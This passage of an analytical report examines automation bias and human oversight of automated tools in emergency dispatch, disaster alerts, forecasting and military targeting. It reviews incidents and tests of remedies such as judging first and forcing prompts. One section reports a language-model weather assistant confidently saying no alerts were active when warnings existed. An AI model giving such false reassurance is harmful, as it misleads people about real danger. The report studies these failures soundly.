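Calls to the nurse line rose by 32%, which Sayre credited to the prompts. A Corti news release had put the increase at 50%, but the department later corrected that figure. No one has published a comparison with similar calls that had no prompts, so other changes could explain part of the rise. It is also impossible to tell whether the rise was good, because the additional callers might have had sprained ankles that would have tied up an ambulance, or some might have been seriously ill.

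Sayre had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers use the nurse line at more similar rates, but this didn't happen. If everybody had followed the software, the rates should have moved closer together. Some dispatchers may still accept almost every prompt while others ignore them all, and a citywide total can't show who they are.

A wrong transfer would also be hard to see in the city's own records, just as a mistaken "low" rating could go unnoticed in a district that inspectors rarely visit. Ambulances that the nurses order are exempt from the city's time standards, and the city doesn't track how long those callers wait. When a council committee asked about this in September 2026, fire chief Harold Scoggins replied that such calls "are now out of our system" (Beekman, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*).

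In the best-known case from the nurse line, Pamela Hogan waited more than 10 hours for an ambulance in 2022 after a dispatcher transferred her. She died without receiving care, according to a lawsuit by her estate, which the ambulance contractor settled in 2026. Her case shows how badly a transfer can go wrong, but it isn't evidence of automation bias because the live prompts didn't exist yet.

The dispute in 2026 has mostly been about the missing evaluation. Sayre told a symposium in 2025 that "we have now validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it for more serious calls. Yet in May 2026 the department had no figures to share on whether the AI had improved outcomes for callers. In September, officials told the council that the University of Washington was evaluating the programme, but gave no details. The Copenhagen paper lists Sayre as a member of that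 university, so it would help to know how independent the evaluators are.

In November, The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) carried another Seattle Times report, which said a city technology officer had warned the department in 2019 that AI could worsen racial and gender bias in life-or-death decisions. Her recommendations included a plan for sharing details with the public, but they apparently led to almost no action. Experts have since called for the city to suspend the prompts until it completes a public evaluation, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026).

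In August, the city published an assessment of a different Corti product. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a trial of note-taking software for ambulance crews. Crews tell patients about the software and switch it off if they object, whereas 911 callers don't learn that an AI is listening. Crews also check the transcript against their own notes, which count as the authoritative record. For the 911 prompts, there is no comparable public record of what the dispatcher would have done before the message appeared.

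The department's main defence is that dispatchers keep the final decision and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. Having no penalty should make them less likely to defer out of fear of blame, but neither point shows how well they judge when to ignore a prompt. Suspending the prompts would prevent any harm they are doing, but the city could then no longer measure that harm. The city could instead hide a random half of the prompts, as the Copenhagen researchers did, and follow up every caller whom the software would have transferred. That would show within months how many people the prompts divert and how many of those later need an ambulance urgently.

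### Colours for earthquakes

Warning agencies also turn automated estimates into labels, usually before anyone has seen the damage. After a large earthquake, the US Geological Survey's PAGER system uses a map of the shaking and data on where people live and on losses in past earthquakes to estimate deaths and economic damage. The alert is green below one death and $1 million of damage, yellow up to 100 deaths or $100 million, orange up to 1,000 deaths or $1 billion, and red beyond that. The worse of the two estimates sets the colour.

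GDACS, a system that the United Nations and the European Commission run for international responders, uses green, orange and red. It also takes into account how vulnerable the affected country is, because it is meant to indicate whether outside help may be needed. The same earthquake can therefore have different colours in the two systems without either being wrong.

The colour can sound more definite than the estimate. Suppose the central estimate is 900 deaths, which makes the alert orange, and that such estimates are typically wrong by a factor of five in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true toll has about a 47% chance of falling in the red band and a 44% chance of falling in the orange. A team that reads "orange" as "not red" would be wrong nearly half the time. PAGER publishes the probabilities for each band alongside the colour.

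Unlike the forecast triggers that released money in Bangladesh, these colours don't commit anybody to act. There seems to be little evidence on whether responders treat them as if they did. The method used on court records would suit this question, since a computer assigns the colours and no assessor can move a borderline earthquake across a threshold. PAGER also revises its estimates as data come in. Researchers could therefore test whether the first colour anchors an agency's response by checking whether agencies that began planning under a yellow alert sent fewer teams than agencies that started later, under the corrected red one.

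### Forecasters who change the model's numbers

Weather forecasters offer a better record of overrides, because both their predictions and the computer's can be checked against the next day's weather. The worry that forecasters would stop thinking dates back at least to 1977, when the American forecaster Leonard Snellman used the phrase "meteorological cancer" for the habit of passing on computer output instead of analysing the weather.

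Later results are more reassuring. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014) compared forecasters at a US government centre with the models they had available. In next-day forecasts of at least an inch of rain, the forecasters scored 20% to 40% better than two American models over two decades, and 5% to 15% better than the leading European one. When they changed a temperature forecast by 8°F or more, they generally improved it by a lot. But they did not beat the best guidance, which blended many model runs and corrected them for known errors.

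These forecasters clearly weren't accepting the models' output without question, and their large changes tended to improve the forecasts. This is weaker evidence about the forecasts they left alone. If a forecaster keeps a wrong number because the model produced it, her forecast is less accurate that day, but her good corrections keep her average high and hide the error. Forecasters also learn every morning whether they were right. Few emergency managers get such regular feedback, and the habit of making large, justified changes may depend on it.

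### A chatbot that cannot see the warning

In October 2026, during a flash flood warning in Tucson, Arizona, a weather assistant built on a language model confidently stated that there were no active alerts, although the National Weather Service had issued two. That version of the assistant had access to the season and the current conditions but not to the alerts.

The assistant's developer then tested how often this happens. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) ran 69 real cases with an active alert and 32 without one through the same Claude model under different conditions. With a neutral prompt and no alert data, the model implied that conditions were calm or there was no threat in 26 of the 69 alert cases (37.7%). With the same prompt and the alerts supplied, it never did.

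Telling the model to state that it had no access to live alerts did not reduce false reassurance. It included the statement in 12 cases but gave false reassurance in 31, slightly more than before, though the increase could be due to chance. Without alert data, the model was no more reliable when there was no alert. It rated the danger as "moderate" or higher in 15 of those 32 cases, so neither its low nor its high ratings were very informative.

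Supplying the alerts created a milder problem. With the neutral prompt, the model raised some alarm in 28 of the 32 quiet cases, mostly at the "minor" level. It raised none with the assistant's full production prompt, which tells it to say plainly when there is no alert. Even real alert data need some checking, because an early version of the test set contained ten tsunami warnings that were broadcast tests.

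The 37.7% figure comes from one model in one week of late October. None of the alerts was in the most serious category, and only nine of the 69 were "severe". Many of the rest were coastal or air-quality notices, for which a calm answer is less dangerous than for a tornado. The computer that logged the alerts was in sleep mode for 77% of the period, so it probably missed many short-lived warnings, such as those for flash floods. Fadurudeen also graded every answer alone and wrote the final grading scheme after seeing the first results. The difference between 26 cases and none is large enough that some disagreement about individual answers would not erase it, but the exact percentage might change.

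The test measures one condition for an error of omission, a system that raises no alarm while a warning is active. It doesn't measure deference, because no people took part. For the error to follow, someone would have to rely on the assistant, miss the official alert on her phone or the radio, and stay at home when she would otherwise have left. How often all of this happens is unknown. It is easiest to imagine for someone who asks the assistant because she wants to know whether she needs to check anything else.

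When a screen shows "no alert", the system may have checked and found nothing, or it may not have checked at all. Fadurudeen recommends that assistants show users which applies.

### What relief workers can report about themselves

Evidence from relief work comes largely from what staff report. *How Are Humanitarians Using Artificial Intelligence in 2025?* (Humanitarian Leadership Academy and Data Friendly Space, 2025) reports a survey of more than 2,500 people in 144 countries about their AI use, training and employers' rules. About 70% said they used AI at work daily or weekly, but only about a fifth said their organisation had a formal policy on it. People chose whether to respond, and AI users were probably more likely to do so, so the true rate of use may be lower.

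How often aid workers use AI doesn't show whether they over-rely on it. A worker who has a chatbot polish her emails every day would give the same answer to a question about frequency as one who lets it rank villages for food deliveries every day. To identify the second worker, who is the concern here, a survey would have to cover what the output was for, what else she had consulted and whether she could have decided against it.

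Even then, she can say whether she had time to check a ranking and whether her manager would have accepted a different one, but probably not how far the ranking influenced her own view, since she never formed one without it. To find out, researchers would need her unaided ranking, as they had unaided estimates from the pathologists.

Interviews are better at showing how people pass a figure on, as they did for the skewed data on Yemen. If a field officer describes dropping her own list of villages after headquarters sent a computed one, her account is good evidence that she did so and of her reason. It doesn't show whether her list was better or how many of her colleagues would have kept theirs.

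## Case reports from military crises

Investigators of a military accident can sometimes find out how much a computer's output influenced the crew, whereas relief workers can seldom say how much a computed ranking influenced them. Warships and missile batteries record some of what their screens show, so investigators can compare the recording with what the crew said and did from minute to minute. The crews also faced real danger, unlike the cadets who sorted pictures of aircraft in an experiment.

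Case reports can't show how often people wrongly defer to a machine, because a crew that shoots down the wrong aircraft faces an inquiry, but hardly anyone writes a report when an operator doubts a false alarm and nothing happens. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov is a famous exception. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts that in 1983 he chose not to alert his superiors when a computerised warning system detected an apparent American missile launch. He was right, but his case doesn't show how many other officers would have done the same.

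A case report also cannot show what the same people would have done without the machine. In a 1992 flight-simulator study described by Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of pilots followed an automated checklist's instruction to shut down an engine that was not on fire, while 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. The automated checklist therefore accounts for about 50 of every 75 errors made with it, and the other 25 would probably have happened anyway. An investigator studying only one of those 75 pilots couldn't tell whether that pilot would have made the mistake without the automated checklist.

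A report can still help locate where a failure began. At the flood centre, the river gauge might freeze and give the model a wrong input, or the gauge might work but the model might mishandle snowmelt and produce a wrong output. The officer might accept a wrong label despite evidence she could easily have checked, which is biased acceptance. Or the rules might require her to follow the label whatever she believed.

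### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Jovchevski and colleagues present the shootings as a tragic example of automation bias. They write that the operators complied with the system's threat classification despite having noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

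The official findings make the Tornado case look less like automation bias. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, the aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. On the screen, it appeared to be coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

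The board found that the system's criteria for such missiles were far too broad, because they covered types from all over the world instead of only those Iraq was likely to use. The crew also lacked a full picture of the airspace because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Tornado's transponder may have failed, but to the crew the missing signal seemed to confirm the label.

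The main failure was therefore a wrong output, and missing information made it harder to catch. The crew could have waited, and the board thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed them if the label had been right. Knowing that some displays were unreliable gave them a reason for doubt, though a much weaker one than evidence that this track was false.

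Training also encouraged Patriot crews to accept the label. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews learned to trust its software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missile labels alongside nine true ones, so nearly a third would have been wrong.

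The F/A-18 case seems to have involved even less human judgment. In Paul Scharre's account in *Army of None* (2018), the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers readied. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired without an order to fire. Mary Cummings, whose 2004 paper Jovchevski and colleagues draw on, wrote that Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. An operator who was still unsure after ten seconds had in effect agreed to fire.

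### The USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly classified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, wrongly overruled it.

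The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had supplied correct readings, but people had to work out from them what the aircraft was. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing and sending a code that civilian flights use, but crew members reported an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. Investigators thought one operator had probably picked up a military code from another aircraft, because his equipment was still trained on the airport the airliner had left. The large displays didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings on a smaller screen.

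The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The investigators suspected that stress and expectation had distorted how the crew read the data. It seems that the crew misread a correct output and the captain relied on what they told him. There is little sign that anyone saw that the aircraft was climbing and refused to believe it, as algorithm aversion would require.

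Learning from only one of these disasters could make the other kind more likely. A Patriot crew that doubted its screen might not have shot down the Tornado, but the Vincennes crew needed to pay closer attention to its own.

### A Chinese ship and a chatbot

In the next case, commanders appear to have acted on a machine's output without knowing its source. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the case in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating across the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship.

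*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried an AI chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Officials examined the report more closely only when the intercept was about to begin, and then called off the operation.

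CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and not every detail came from all four. In the CNN passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that military aircraft were in the air. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) attributes both details to all four. Only one source is quoted as calling the report "entirely false" and saying that it "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

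Ynet reports that the chatbot could have been a commercial product or one built for the government. Keating writes that CNN's account doesn't establish exactly how the analyst used the chatbot to reach the conclusion, or how officials found the error. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN did not specify the ship's destination.

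These gaps make it hard to judge the analyst. Keating calls the incident an apparent "textbook example" of automation bias, but that depends on what evidence the analyst could have checked. If the manifest plainly listed machine parts for a cement works, the analyst neglected readily available contrary evidence. If it contained only an ambiguous code that the chatbot misread, the analyst may have seriously failed to verify the output, but had no contrary evidence to ignore. If CNN's sources are right, there is good evidence that the chatbot's output was wrong, but it is only plausible that the analyst accepted it because of automation bias.

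The commanders made a different mistake. They trusted a report because it came in a format that, as Ynet notes, military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. The report acted as an institutional anchor for them, because boarding teams and aircrews began preparing based on a classification that none of them had made. A warning about over-trusting AI would not have helped a commander who didn't know AI was involved.

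The analyst might have got the cargo wrong even without AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies crisis simulations at Stanford, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the origin of the data. Her explanation of how AI could make such errors worse is reasonable, but one incident isn't enough to measure the effect.

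According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the services had no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in targeting. This doesn't establish an error rate, which would require counts of both those errors and the AI-assisted reports that were correct. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senators have asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to examine the incident. Their letter refers only to a "potential" AI hallucination.

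### Lavender and the rules behind it

The Israeli military used a system called Lavender in Gaza to process data on a large population and produce lists of suspected militants. The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system's decisions early in the war, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. One intelligence officer told the magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and sources said that the main check was whether the person was male. The military denied that it relied on Lavender in this way. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

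Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect. Citing later reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin, they attribute the military's use of Lavender to the confidence levels commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. On this view, commanders chose how certain the system had to be, and analysts worked to that standard.

The choice of cut-off can matter more than anything an analyst does afterwards. Suppose a strict cut-off produces 1,000 names, 3% of them wrong, and a looser one produces 5,000, 10% of them wrong. The looser cut-off raises the number of people wrongly listed from 30 to 500, even though analysts trust the system no more than before.

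The two accounts differ more about how long analysts took than about who was responsible. Sources in the +972 article also said that the army had approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring a thorough check of each name. If commanders knew about a 10% error rate and accepted it, they chose to tolerate that many mistakes and did not overestimate the system's accuracy. The objection to that choice is moral and legal rather than psychological.

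Jovchevski and colleagues similarly conclude that the resulting deaths were not due to automation bias if it is unreasonable to suppose that the analysts had time to verify a target or act on what they found. They call such cases "wrongful use or malicious misuse" of the system. Whether an analyst was biased or following rules depends here on who set the pace. An analyst who had an hour for each name but spent 20 seconds may well have trusted Lavender too much. If orders allowed only 20 seconds, the analyst could hardly have done more. To find out who set the pace, investigators would need the orders, the staffing records and the times at which analysts opened and approved each file.

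### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, an American strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The best-supported explanation is incorrect input data. According to preliminary findings reported by CNN and relayed by Military Times, US Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that former military leaders thought the site would have been selected in advance, while AI mostly helped find unknown or moving targets.

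Later reports make over-reliance on AI a more plausible factor. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review listed over-reliance on AI as a contributing factor, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery and staffing cuts. The headline goes further than those findings. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a Los Angeles Times report that identified two central failures: an intelligence analyst's note identifying the site as a school was missed, and computer systems did not communicate with each other.

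The note is the most useful clue. If the people who approved the strike could have opened it but relied on the targeting system instead, that would point to automation bias. If it was stored in a system they could not see, they had no contrary evidence to ignore. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported that, as of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry and the role of AI was unresolved.

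## Measures meant to reduce over-reliance and how well they work

Remedies for automation bias are meant for someone like the duty officer, who can read the farmer's message but may not look, or may look and follow the label anyway. If the people who approved the strike in Minab had no way to open the note about the school, only better-connected computers would have helped them. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies on lay people and clinicians, online or in laboratories, so any estimate of how well they would work in a control room is partly guesswork.

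### Writing down a judgment first

An agency could hide the label until the officer has entered her own estimate. She would probably have to open the log to make that estimate, and she would then compare the label with it instead of starting from the label.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether 150 people in Spain were more accurate when they made a judgment before seeing an AI system's rating. Participants read witness statements about three defendants, and a fictitious AI system rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low. The rating fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. In the third case, 66% of the participants who judged before seeing the rating were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it.

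The wrong rating clearly did harm, but the people who judged first had not yet seen it when they gave their first answers. Once they saw it and had to confirm or change it, only 43% gave the right answer, not significantly more than the 34% among people who saw the rating from the start. At least 17 of the 49 people who had been right at first changed their minds. Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended up siding with the AI, while 32 chose "medium", an option the AI never used. An officer who first thinks "high" and then sees "low" might similarly settle on "moderate".

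An experiment by Green and Chen, cited by Agudo and colleagues, had more encouraging results. People estimated the chance that defendants would miss court or be rearrested, and they were most accurate when they gave an estimate before seeing the algorithm's and could then revise it. Romeo and Conti describe more mixed results among radiologists and cardiologists. Seeing the AI's reading first improved their overall accuracy but made the AI's errors more harmful. When they judged first, some stuck to their own answer, and others came to trust the AI too much because its answer had matched theirs.

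A flood officer can usually spare the few seconds it takes to type one number. The agency also needs that number to calculate weight of advice, so the practice may be worth adopting even if it changes few decisions. A dispatcher on a cardiac arrest call has less time, but the software could save whatever she has already entered before it shows her an alert.

### Prompts that make people stop and think

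"Cognitive forcing functions" are designs that interrupt the quick acceptance of advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran an influential early test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong in a quarter of the questions. In some designs, participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to answer first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. These are the results for picking out the right ingredient:

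| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right answer over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced the damage from wrong AI advice, but people with no AI still did much better on the questions where the advice was wrong. For the complete answer, including the replacement, the share who followed wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance.

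Across all questions, the forcing designs barely improved accuracy. Because three quarters of the advice was correct, the table implies that people who received correct advice were right about 72% of the time when they saw it immediately and 67% of the time in the forcing designs. That gap is small enough to be chance, but it is consistent with *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022), which says that forcing functions also reduce reliance on correct advice.

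If both differences are real, the value of a prompt depends on how often the system is wrong. The prompt adds 19 right answers per 100 cases with wrong advice and loses 5 per 100 cases with correct advice, so the gains and losses balance when about one output in five is wrong. With a system that is wrong only one time in 20, the prompt would lead to nearly 4 fewer right answers per 100 cases. An agency might still accept that if the prompt prevented missed floods and the added errors were needless patrols.

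Newer results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric decisions about violence risk, a task much closer to VioGén's than spotting carbohydrates in the meal experiment. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. According to Romeo and Conti, the interventions in the meal experiment had also helped such people less. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing functions may have made automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians.

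The published difficulty ratings from the meal experiment were almost identical across designs, at 2.84 and 2.86 out of 5, although Romeo and Conti also say that participants found the forcing designs more mentally demanding. Participants did rate the forcing designs as more complex, which could matter to staff who have to learn a system quickly.

Copenhagen's dispatchers took an average of 1.7 minutes to recognise a cardiac arrest, and a 30-second wait would add nearly 30% to that. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forcing designs, so an emergency service has little reason to choose the wait. A flood centre could show prompts only when a score is near a cut-off or an unread message contradicts the label. This would probably cause less fatigue than a prompt on every screen, but the centre would have to test it.

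### Explanations that people can check

Romeo and Conti's review found that explanations do not reliably reduce over-reliance, even though they should expose bad reasoning. In one study, heat maps showed radiologists which parts of a mammogram had influenced the AI. The maps improved accuracy when the AI was right, but radiologists tended to over-diagnose when it was wrong, probably because they concentrated on the highlighted areas. Explanations also failed to offset wrong advice in a personnel-selection study with 1,403 participants. In a third study, 41 people screened chemotherapy prescriptions, and none of the four types of explanation tested significantly improved their detection of wrong recommendations.

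Vasconcelos and colleagues argue, plausibly, that whether explanations work depends on how people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefits of doing so. *AI Watchdog* reports that in their five studies, with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task unaided. The task was to solve mazes, and tracing a proposed route through a maze is much quicker than finding one.

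By this standard, telling the duty officer that rainfall contributed 40% of the score is useless, because she can't check it. A line that read "river gauge unchanged since 00:00" would let her see within seconds that the gauge had probably frozen.

Another approach is to show similar past cases instead of a prediction, including some that support a different conclusion. Romeo and Conti report that this encouraged reflection in a study of 16 orthopaedists, too few to show much about their decisions. A flood centre could list the last ten nights with similar readings and whether the valley flooded each time.

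### Practice, accountability and training

Staff who have never seen a system fail may not recognise a failure. Romeo and Conti cite a proposal by Nourani and colleagues to show people both correct and wrong outputs before they start using a system. An experiment by the same team suggests that the order matters. People who saw the system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. Practising only on failures might therefore produce algorithm aversion.

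Practice with a realistic error rate is also slow. If one output in 50 is wrong, an officer who works through 50 examples will see about one error. Agencies could instead plant wrong labels in routine exercises over several months, which would take staff time, but not during an emergency.

The evidence on accountability is mixed. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues in which 93 people chose job candidates with an AI dashboard. Stressing their responsibility did not significantly change how thoroughly they checked the AI's recommendations, but telling them the system could make errors did. But in an older flight-simulation experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), students made fewer automation-bias errors when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

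The effect of accountability probably depends on what people have to answer for. If an officer's superiors question her only when she departs from the risk label, accountability gives her a reason to follow it. To encourage checking, they would also have to review cases in which she followed a label that turned out to be wrong.

Training is the remedy agencies mention most readily. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, but they were not randomly assigned to military education, so the comparison cannot show that training caused the difference. A small experiment with 40 university students comes closer to testing training. Romeo and Conti report that background knowledge about lending helped non-experts rely less on an AI's wrong loan predictions.

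But expertise gives only partial protection. Among 27 radiologists reading mammograms, wrong AI advice cut accuracy from 80% to 20% for the least experienced and from 82% to 46% for the most experienced. For the duty officer, a course in how rivers and gauges behave may be more useful than a general warning about automation bias, because she needs to know that a flat gauge reading during a storm is suspicious.

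### Changing the label itself

Agencies could also change what the screen shows. The duty officer's "moderate" might become any of these:

| Change | What she would see | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Number and range | "58, probably 52 to 64; 'high' starts at 60" | Tests of numbers and confidence figures, with mixed results |
| Missing data | "No reading from the lower gauge since midnight" | A proposal, with one related test on a chatbot |
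| Expiry time | "Valid until 04:00" | In use for US terrorism alerts |
| Assessment without an action | "Chance of flood: 39%", with the evacuation rules kept separate | Indirect evidence from Kentucky |
| Log of decisions and outcomes | "Label kept or changed because …" | A proposal in several fields |

The officer could see from the range how close the call was. If the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 points, a score of 58 means there is a 37% chance that the true figure is 60 or more. But the range only helps if it is accurate. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review that experts wrote for the European Commission's emergency centre, warns that current models may be overconfident when conditions differ from their training data. The range could then be too narrow on the nights when the officer most needs to know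 how uncertain the score is.

Showing users how confident the AI is has also had little success so far. In the meal experiment, it worked no better than the explanation alone, and the experiments with jurors showed that people often misread probabilities. More detailed scores may still encourage checking. Kupfer and colleagues found that people spent less time examining a dashboard with a single matching score than one with separate scores for education, skills and personality, though their decisions were no worse with the single score.

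SAPEA recommends telling users when they should not rely on a system, and a note about missing data would be one way to do that. In Fadurudeen's chatbot test, such a note was a poor substitute for the missing data, but it might still lead readers to check more carefully.

Giving risk labels an expiry time helps keep them from staying in place indefinitely, because someone has to review the case before extending the label. This does little good if the reviewer can extend it with one click. An expired label must also look different from a label of "no risk".

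One measure is to show officers a risk estimate without a recommended action. The best clue to its effect comes from Kentucky, where bail decisions shifted when the state added recommendations to existing risk levels. An officer who saw only a probability would probably feel freer to use her own judgment, but she would also need time to decide how to respond, and residents of two similar valleys might be treated differently.

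A short log takes little time to keep. If officers have to fill in a form only when they override a label, overriding becomes harder, so the log should cover a sample of accepted labels too. The agency also has to record what happened afterwards.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can remain aware of automation bias, which it describes as the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Overseers must also be able to interpret, disregard and override the output. Organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not specify what share of errors these people should catch.

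The Act's list of high-risk uses, as quoted by SAPEA, includes systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for dispatching police, firefighters or ambulances, or triage emergency patients. Tools like those in the Danish and Swedish trials would probably count as high-risk. According to SAPEA, the list leaves out general early-warning and risk-prediction tools unless they directly affect dispatch. These duties might therefore not apply to the duty officer's flood label, even though it determines whether a valley evacuates. The Act also exempts systems that member states use for military or national security purposes.

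These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including emergency calls and triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

SAPEA's advice gives more practical detail than the Act. SAPEA proposes uncertainty ranges, explicit criteria for overrides, decision logs, rehearsals and training in the use of AI. It also says there appears to be no evidence yet on how much human control suits different uses in crisis management. Its proposals are sensible, but they rest largely on general principles and research from other fields, such as medicine.

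*SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), a voluntary framework for humanitarian agencies, sorts uses of AI into three tiers by risk. For the highest tier, it recommends a manual step that makes staff review an output before accepting it, a brief written reason for accepting or overriding it, training about cognitive shortcuts, and a display of the model's confidence. The recommendation on written reasons is well designed because it covers acceptance as well as overrides.

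The advice for the lowest tier is less convincing. McElhinney and colleagues suggest only that agencies raise awareness of cognitive shortcuts and ask the model for its reasoning, which may not help if the reasoning is hard to check. Their example is caseworkers who rely on an AI score to decide which protection cases come first, and a wrong score could leave someone in danger. McElhinney and colleagues place a similar tool in the middle tier elsewhere.

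### Can a biased overseer be a safeguard?

Rules that put a person in charge of a machine rely on that person to notice its errors, which is a weak safeguard if people tend to stop checking. Romeo and Conti, citing Ruschemeier and Hondrich, criticise existing regulations for treating human oversight as a catch-all solution even though automation bias can persist under it. Making people aware of this bias may also change little if, like Paulus's crisis experts, they see it mainly in others.

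Suppose a system is wrong in 50 cases out of 1,000. An overseer who corrects 20% of the wrong outputs and mistakenly changes 1% of the right ones removes 10 errors and adds 9 or 10 new ones. The total number of errors stays about the same, but the agency can now blame the overseer for them. If she corrected 60% of the wrong outputs, there would be about 20 fewer errors. The case for oversight therefore depends heavily on the share of wrong outputs that overseers correct, which agencies seldom know.

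How vigilant people are depends on the job they have to do. Patriot operators with ten seconds to veto an engagement could hardly check anything. Copenhagen's dispatchers heard the callers themselves, so they had something to check an alert against. Romeo and Conti explain that Agudo and colleagues would reverse the roles, so that people make the decision and the AI gives a second opinion and points out possible errors.

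Human oversight is a convincing safeguard only when overseers have time, evidence of their own and permission to disagree. Even a second opinion can mislead, as it did when participants in Agudo's experiment gave up correct verdicts. SAPEA notes that crisis tools now in use do not consistently have a human in the loop, or have not had that arrangement tested under stress. An agency can test its own overseers by planting wrong labels in exercises and counting how many they catch. If they catch few, the agency should change their job or stop counting them as a safeguard.
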